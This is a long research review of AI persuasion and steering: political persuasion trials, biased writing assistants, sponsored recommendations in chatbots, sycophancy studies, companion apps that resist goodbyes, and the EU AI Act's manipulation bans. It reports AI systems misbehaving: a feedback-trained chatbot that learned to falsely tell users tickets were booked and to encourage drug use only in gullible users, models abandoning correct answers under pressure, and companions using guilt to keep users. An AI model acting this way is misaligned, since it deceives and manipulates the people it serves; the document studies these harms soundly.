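Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check more than 466,000 claims from the 2025 trials, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also much less accurate than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive. With the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average combination.

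The false claims seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Telling one model to make things up lowered its accuracy without making it more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 political trials and the voter study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to keep producing claims may run out of good ones. In the study by Lin and colleagues, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told all the models to be truthful.

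Readers cannot be relied on to notice false claims. In the contest with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied (0.05). People also felt they had learned something from false claims about as often as from true ones.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model persuades people of true claims more easily than false ones. Nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was told to argue for or against it and was allowed to lie. Both versions changed belief substantially, and people rated the one promoting the conspiracy as more informative. However, a later correction reversed its effect, and an instruction to give only accurate information made it far less effective.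 GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. How accurate a model is when it persuades therefore depends heavily on what developers train it to do and what they let others instruct it to do.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained after a month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month. In the contest with human persuaders, which had the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

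Most of the political effect therefore fades within a year. The effect in the original conspiracy study lasted better, at least for two months. Perhaps this is because people who give up a conspiracy theory rarely hear it defended again, while arguments about immigration or tax are hard to avoid.

### Writing assistants

A system can also shift opinions without arguing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to favour one answer. Independent judges found that their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and the writers' own opinions leaned the same way in a survey afterwards.

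*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* repeated the result with autocomplete suggestions in two later experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes moved by about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most users thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the bias, and warning them about it made little difference.

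A suggestion can change a writer's mind even if the writer rejects it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write with an assistant spend less time recalling their own ideas and more time judging and developing the ones on the screen. Even someone who rejects a suggestion has spent a moment on the assistant's point instead of looking for another. The suggestions can be slanted without anyone intending it, since a model can pick up a slant from its training data.

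### Adverts and product recommendations

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT with adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. By late October it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had put adverts in the AI summaries above its search results but, as of January, not in its Gemini app.

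Under the rules in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adverts are labelled, appear separately from the answer and do not influence it. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the adverts they have responded to before, though users can switch personalisation off. It does not show adverts to people it believes are under 18, or beside sensitive topics such as health and politics. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI chooses an advert by using a language model to infer, from several messages, what the user wants. Advertisers do not see the chats.

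Showing an advert beside a chatbot's answer is very different from having the chatbot recommend the advertiser's product. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified the promoted books. It gives the share of the books each person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across people, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

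| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that talked them up | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that talked them up, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that talked them up but hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

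Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so placement alone had little effect, and the chatbot's sales talk accounted for most of the influence. Labels and a warning roughly doubled detection but did not significantly reduce sales of the sponsored books. The chatbot had about a third less influence when its intent was hidden, but still much more than the search page.

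The harm here is less obvious. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as anyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were, on average, as good as the rest. A real sponsor might pay to promote a product because it is overpriced or hard to sell.

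If OpenAI keeps to its rules, its standard adverts are closest to neutral placement. Its newer "Sponsored Agents" are harder to classify. OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* in September 2026 that it was testing this format, which lets people who click on an advert chat with an agent that a business has paid for. It resembles the chatbot with labels, from which more than half of participants chose a sponsored book. But people who click on an advert are already interested, so that figure may not apply to them.

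### Do paid experiments overstate real effects?

Nearly all these participants were paid volunteers given a topic to discuss, and they might never have had the conversation outside a study. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this problem, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the trials suggest. Participants in the 2025 trials could stop after two turns but stayed for seven on average, so their attention was not entirely forced. The effects that lasted for months also suggest that people were not just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But neither point shows how often people have such conversations in ordinary life.

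Velez and colleagues ran the best test so far. They built an assistant running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, they gave some participants' assistants a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening, and kept it in place for eight weeks. Another group used the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive chat on the subject.

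The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open chat. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the gap arose because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the team added economic news and suggested questions to the home screen. The instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument from the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it worked only through those conversations, its effect on the people it reached was:

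0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Rarity therefore explains a factor of about two, leaving a factor of about five. The hidden arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. The open chat's effect was also measured immediately, whereas the effects of most hidden arguments had days or weeks to fade.

Subtle steering can have a larger effect when people do discuss the topic. Earlier in the study, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the assistant, which described it more favourably to some than to others. This shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

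The hidden campaign made people slightly more likely to say the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing more users. The researchers held back by changing only the system prompt, without training the model to persuade, and by telling it not to arouse suspicion. But they also chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change and paid people to use the assistant often, both of which should have made the effect larger than in ordinary use.

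Few people seem to discuss elections with chatbots. In an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026, cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Campaigns can also start the conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes some that use AI to exchange texts with voters, who can ignore them.

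Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion were as powerful in practice as in studies, its effects should be visible in the world by now, and that they are not. This is evidence against very large effects, but a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election and still be hard to detect in the result.

The reassuring field evidence is about politics, which users rarely bring up with chatbots. But people do ask chatbots what to buy, so a chatbot that favoured a sponsor could influence them without having to raise the subject itself. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

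## Flattery and emotional dependence in chatbots

Most persuasion experiments used chatbots instructed to change people's minds, but training can also produce steering without such instructions. If people tend to rate answers that agree with them higher, a model trained on those ratings may become more agreeable, whether or not its developer wants that. This tendency, called sycophancy, is the best-studied form of unintended steering. Companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants, raise the related worry that they keep users by manipulating their emotions.

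### From rating to reward to behaviour

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave an argument more praise if the user said they liked it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. They also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, even though the assistants could name the right one when asked.

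To find out why, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the better answer. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's picks. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points.

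A preference that weak can still have a large effect on a chatbot. Suppose raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. Running the usual reward formula backwards gives the difference in score that a reward model would learn:

r(agreeable) − r(other) = ln(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24

Raters picked the other answer 44% of the time, but the agreeable one always has the higher score. A chatbot trained purely to maximise the score would always give the agreeable answer, unless something else, such as accuracy, raised the other answer's score by more than 0.24.

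Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 misconceptions, each with a sycophantic answer chosen as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The reward model scored this answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable on the harder misconceptions.

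### How much comes from people's ratings

Ratings are only part of the explanation, since Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues therefore put more of the responsibility on developers' choice of training examples than on users' tastes. But they studied training on pairs of answers, not on the clicks of people using a product.

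Agreeing with a user is sometimes right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only where the user needed correcting or challenging. Across three sets of human ratings, people slightly preferred the more validating answer, often in cases where the user had a point. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the preference depended on who was rating. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more validating answer by 23 percentage points, while raters in a dataset covering five countries favoured the less validating one by about 2 points.

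Sycophancy can also increase after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A chatbot's memory feature supplies similar information.

Preference training therefore seems to add to a tendency models already have. How much it adds depends on whose approval the developer uses and how much weight the developer gives it.

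### Singling out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot directly on users' approval. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs or violence and rated it well if it encouraged them, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training. In another setting, where a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their tickets were booked.

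The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It did this even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. The chatbot earned the most reward by telling the two groups apart, because treating everyone the same way would have lost it the approval of one group or the other.

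Attempts to fix this only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to screen out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and began talking people out of their trips, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

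Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the chatbot that targeted the 2% from the original model. These tests average over ordinary questions, so they miss behaviour that only a few users see. The experiment involved no real people, so it shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often such behaviour occurs in commercial products. Williams and colleagues argue that the risk is real if even a small minority of users give feedback like this.

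### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a similar problem in a public product, one with 500 million weekly users at the time. The update combined several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April.

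Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea they gave it and supporting delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but the launch process did not include a test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the good evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

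The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to score well on such measures.

By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update the next day. Its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the failure down to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities. A few days later it announced changes to its launch process:

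- It would test for sycophancy before each launch.
- Problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if the A/B results were good.
- Testers' judgement would count for more, and some users could opt in to try new versions early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, in which the company calls its assessment of the causes early. OpenAI does not say how much each change contributed, and it thinks memory also made the flattery worse in some cases.

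### Sycophancy in 2026

The problem extended beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with human advice-givers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time.

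In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in much longer conversations. A language model played a user who was sure of something false and came up with a new argument at every turn, for up to 25 turns. The false belief was a factual error in half the tests and a stereotype in the other half. The researchers counted a model as giving in only if it stated the user's claim as a general truth in its own voice.

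| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model didn't give the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 also did the scoring, which might have favoured it, although a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Few people would argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, but the results are also poor within five turns, which is quite an ordinary length for a conversation.

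In one conversation about how traffic lights detect cars, DeepSeek's model gave in at the twelfth turn. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained no correction. Among models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed. More knowledge alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Emotional appeals were the tactic most likely to weaken a model's position, which is a concern for companion chatbots because much of their conversation is emotional.

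### What flattery does to judgement and relationships

Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less agreeable one. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic chatbot's users rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined disputes. Making the chatbot less warm or telling people that the advice came from a human did not change the effects. In the 2025 preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues add that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain the effects. People still rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

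In the imagined disputes, the less agreeable advice told people they were wrong, so criticism may explain part of the difference. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison by including a neutral chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed. In the main trial, which lasted three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day or used no chatbot.

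Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they did not spend less time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them, and the analysis suggests that this comparison explains much of the drop in satisfaction. In a separate experiment, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more. This is somewhat at odds with Cheng and colleagues' results, though people can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more.

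When 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. User choice is therefore an unreliable remedy for sycophancy. Offering several personalities, as OpenAI promised, could leave many people with the most flattering one.

### When users say goodbye

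Some companion chatbots not only agree with users but also discourage them from ending a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. Companion apps therefore often receive a clear signal that a user is about to leave.

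The researchers then held 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps, using GPT-4o to write the user's messages, and ended each with a goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to delay the user's departure. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no such replies, so companion apps can evidently work without them. The audit cannot show whether the companies designed the other apps to behave this way or the behaviour arose from the models' training.

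To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics from the apps. The table shows how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit and what people did after receiving it.

| Companion's reply | Share of manipulative replies | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
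|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has something more to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, which plays on the fear of missing out, while anger led people to send more messages in response to all five tactics. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Guilt had no measurable role, although 15 minutes with a chatbot may be too short to produce much of it. About three-quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, as they might with a person who wouldn't let them go.

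The participants were paid and were meeting the companion for the first time, and staying an extra minute or so does not amount to dependence. The results of a further experiment are more worrying for regulation. People read one of the replies and said how they would react. Needy and forceful messages made them more likely to want to quit the app and warn others. The hint did not, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Customers' annoyance may therefore discourage companies from using the crudest tactics but not the most effective one.

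### Trials on loneliness and dependence

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the largest early trial of chatbot use over several weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

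On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could have caused both changes. At equal amounts of use, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, though these advantages shrank with heavier use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any topic. These comparisons are weaker because the voice groups also chose to talk for longer, and adjusting for time spent, which the assigned version affected, loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

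People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. The study did not assign how long each person used it, so heavy use may have caused the loneliness, or people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot. The average participant used it for only about five minutes a day, and most had never used a companion app.

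*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a smaller trial that did include a group without a chatbot. Researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion or to play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

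The only evidence for longer periods is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but the correction had to account for nearly two-thirds of the original sample. As in the OpenAI and MIT trial, lower wellbeing could also have led to the heavier use.

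### Relief, attachment and dependence

There is also evidence that companions relieve loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which companions did so largely because users felt heard. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of how chatbots respond to users who are becoming isolated and dependent, cites a 2026 study in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. These results may be compatible with the three-week trial that found no overall effect, since a conversation can comfort someone briefly without making them less lonely weeks later. That brief comfort may still be valuable to people who have nobody to call.

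The same person can show both benefits and warning signs. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users, found no direct link between session length and loneliness. It identified a group, "Fulfilled Dependent Users", who scored among the highest for problematic use. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which discusses the same research, these users also reported less loneliness. A platform or regulator that looked only at problematic use or only at loneliness would therefore miss either the benefit or the warning signs.

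The questionnaires are part of the difficulty. The OpenAI and MIT trial measured emotional dependence partly by how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. Many people would say the same about a close friend. Replika users described something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play from the app. Their reaction shows that they were attached to their companions and that a company can hurt people by changing a product overnight, but not that having a companion left them worse off.

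Asking what the attachment displaces and whether the person can leave is more informative. Someone who talks to a companion every night and still sees friends is in a different position from someone who has stopped answering their friends' calls. A user who wishes they used the app less also has a problem that a contented user may not have. The companion's behaviour is easier to judge than the user's state of mind. *CoMPASS* tests extreme cases, in which a user has withdrawn from other people and become almost totally dependent on the chatbot, because both sides of the debate would consider it wrong to encourage that. In the much more ordinary case of a user saying goodbye, the companion can respect the goodbye without anyone having to decide whether the user is too attached.

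## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative and exploitative techniques

The first parts of the European Union's AI Act began to apply in February 2025, including Article 5, which lists practices that are illegal outright. The first two concern steering. Point (a) bans certain manipulative techniques, whoever the target is. Point (b) bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both bans are narrower than they sound, mainly because they apply only where significant harm has happened or is reasonably likely. Companion software that pleads with users not to log off, for example, is not automatically banned.

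The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these bans. The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation (paragraph 5). But the Commission wrote them partly for the regulators who enforce the Act, so they are the best available guide to how those regulators will act.

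### The elements of Article 5(1)(a)

A practice is illegal under point (a) only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
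4. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission treats the third and fourth conditions as one. It also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm (paragraphs 60 and 61).

The first condition is rarely in doubt for a commercial product. It covers free services as well as paid ones (paragraph 12), and applies to both the company that provides a system and any business that deploys it (paragraph 62). Research before release is exempt, but testing in real-world conditions is not (paragraphs 30 and 32), so a platform could not avoid the ban by describing an A/B test on its users as research.

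### Where persuasion ends

A subliminal technique works outside conscious awareness, such as an image flashed too quickly to notice (paragraphs 64 and 65). A purposefully manipulative technique is designed or objectively aimed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or a vulnerability (paragraph 67). A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information (paragraph 70). According to Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a technique can also count if people know about it but cannot resist it, so openly making someone feel guilty could qualify.

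The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes this as influence that is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it up, though it may appeal to emotion as well as reason (paragraph 128). Its example is a system that personalises recommendations using transparent algorithms and the user's own preferences and controls.

Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself (paragraph 133). It becomes manipulative if, for instance, software secretly detects consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy (paragraph 129). This resembles the targeting of anxious teenagers in the leaked Facebook document. Such a practice would still have to cause significant harm to be illegal.

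The European Commission says the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so" (paragraph 69), although the word "purposefully" seems to require a person with a purpose. Requiring one would exclude most of what feeds and chatbots learn in training. A model might pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because they earn higher ratings from users, a point for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues. The Commission takes the same view of deception that a system learns because it improves performance (paragraph 73). On this reading, the ban could reach a commercial version of the simulated therapy chatbot that learned to encourage drug use only in its most gullible users.

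The ban does not cover manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't explain how to tell incidental behaviour from learned behaviour, so much will depend on how careful the provider was, which is close to Klenk's idea of manipulation as careless influence. A chatbot's unintended errors may also fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is not meant for or used in sensitive areas such as health or elections (paragraph 73).

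A court might not go this far. The Commission itself says that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines (paragraph 57). A company could use that principle to argue that "purposefully" has its ordinary meaning.

### How much distortion, and how much harm

Material distortion is a substantial effect on behaviour rather than a minor influence (paragraph 76). The European Commission takes this concept from EU consumer law and, as in that law, usually considers how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. If the manipulation is highly personalised, regulators may consider its effect on particular individuals instead (paragraph 81). This matters for chatbots because an average user might dismiss a reply that would badly mislead someone in distress.

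The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic (paragraph 86). To decide whether it is significant, regulators should consider how severe, widespread and lasting it is, whether it builds up, and how vulnerable the affected people are (paragraph 92). Bruises or temporary discomfort would not normally count as significant, but a serious effect on someone's health would (paragraph 93).

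A system can be banned even if nobody intended the harm. The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that pushes some users to exercise without rest or water (paragraph 84). If the provider could reasonably expect those users to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and did not take suitable precautions, the system is illegal even though it was meant to keep people healthy. But a provider is not responsible for someone who becomes depressed because of events in their own life that the provider could not have known about (paragraph 96).

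### Age, disability and circumstances

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability people have because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if the systems use no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It still requires material distortion and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that people in these groups may already be less able to make one (paragraph 113).

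Age covers children under 18 and older people (paragraphs 104 to 106), and disability covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments (paragraph 108). Social or economic situation includes extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and can include temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt (paragraph 109). Using low-income postcodes to target desperate people with predatory loans would be an example of exploiting this kind of vulnerability (paragraph 110). Targeting people by their phone model would not count, because it is only a loose sign of wealth (paragraph 111).

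Loneliness does not count as a social or economic situation, because anyone can experience it (paragraph 109). An AI companion that exploits lonely adults would therefore be banned only if it met the stricter conditions of point (a).

The Commission's example closest to social media design is a game that analyses how each child plays and uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play (paragraph 105). The Commission raises the same concern about any AI system that uses addictive reward schedules to keep young people dependent on a service, and lists anxiety, depression and eating disorders among the possible harms (paragraph 116). Providers may still try to keep children engaged if they respect their autonomy and safety and cause no significant harm. An endless feed also delivers rewards unpredictably, because users don't know whether they will enjoy the next video,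 but it is unclear from these passages whether that is enough for the ban to apply. In uncertain cases involving vulnerable groups, the Commission recommends a precautionary approach (paragraph 115).

### A feed, a shopping assistant and a companion

The table applies point (a) to three simplified products used by adults. The verdicts follow the Commission's reading, and a court could disagree.

| | Feed ranked by engagement | Shopping assistant that favours sponsors | Companion that discourages leaving |
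|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Doubtful, unless it works on a weakness | Likely if it misleads buyers | Likely if it claims feelings it lacks |
| Material distortion | Possible | Likely | Weak for one goodbye, stronger over months |
| Significant harm | Unlikely for most users | Unlikely for cheap goods | Possible if users become dependent |
| Illegal? | Probably not | Probably not | Only with good evidence of harm |

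An ordinary feed resembles the personalised recommendations that the European Commission treats as persuasion rather than manipulation, at least if users can understand and adjust the feed. A feed that has learned to keep sad users watching by showing them sad videos is more suspect, though the platform could argue that this pattern is incidental. For most users, the harm would still be too slight for the ban to apply, since a wasted evening is not a significant harm. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely from a music service that detects listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, but it specifies that the service avoids playing people too many depressing songs (paragraph 134). A platform that knowingly kept sending a depressed user thousands of depressing videos would have a much weaker defence.

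The evidence of distortion is strongest for the shopping assistant. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot's sales talk more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. If the chatbot misled people about the books, or about why it was praising them, the technique could well count as deceptive. But buying the wrong e-book is not a significant harm, so the ban would not apply. It might apply if the goods were expensive or dangerous. One of the Commission's examples under point (b) is a system that targets older people whose judgement has declined and sells them costly medical treatments or insurance they do not need (paragraph 117).

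The technique is easier to establish with the companion. If it says it will be lonely, it presents false information to influence someone's behaviour. But in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, companions' emotional replies kept people in the conversation for less than two minutes on average. That is hardly a substantial distortion of behaviour, so a regulator would have to look at months of use.

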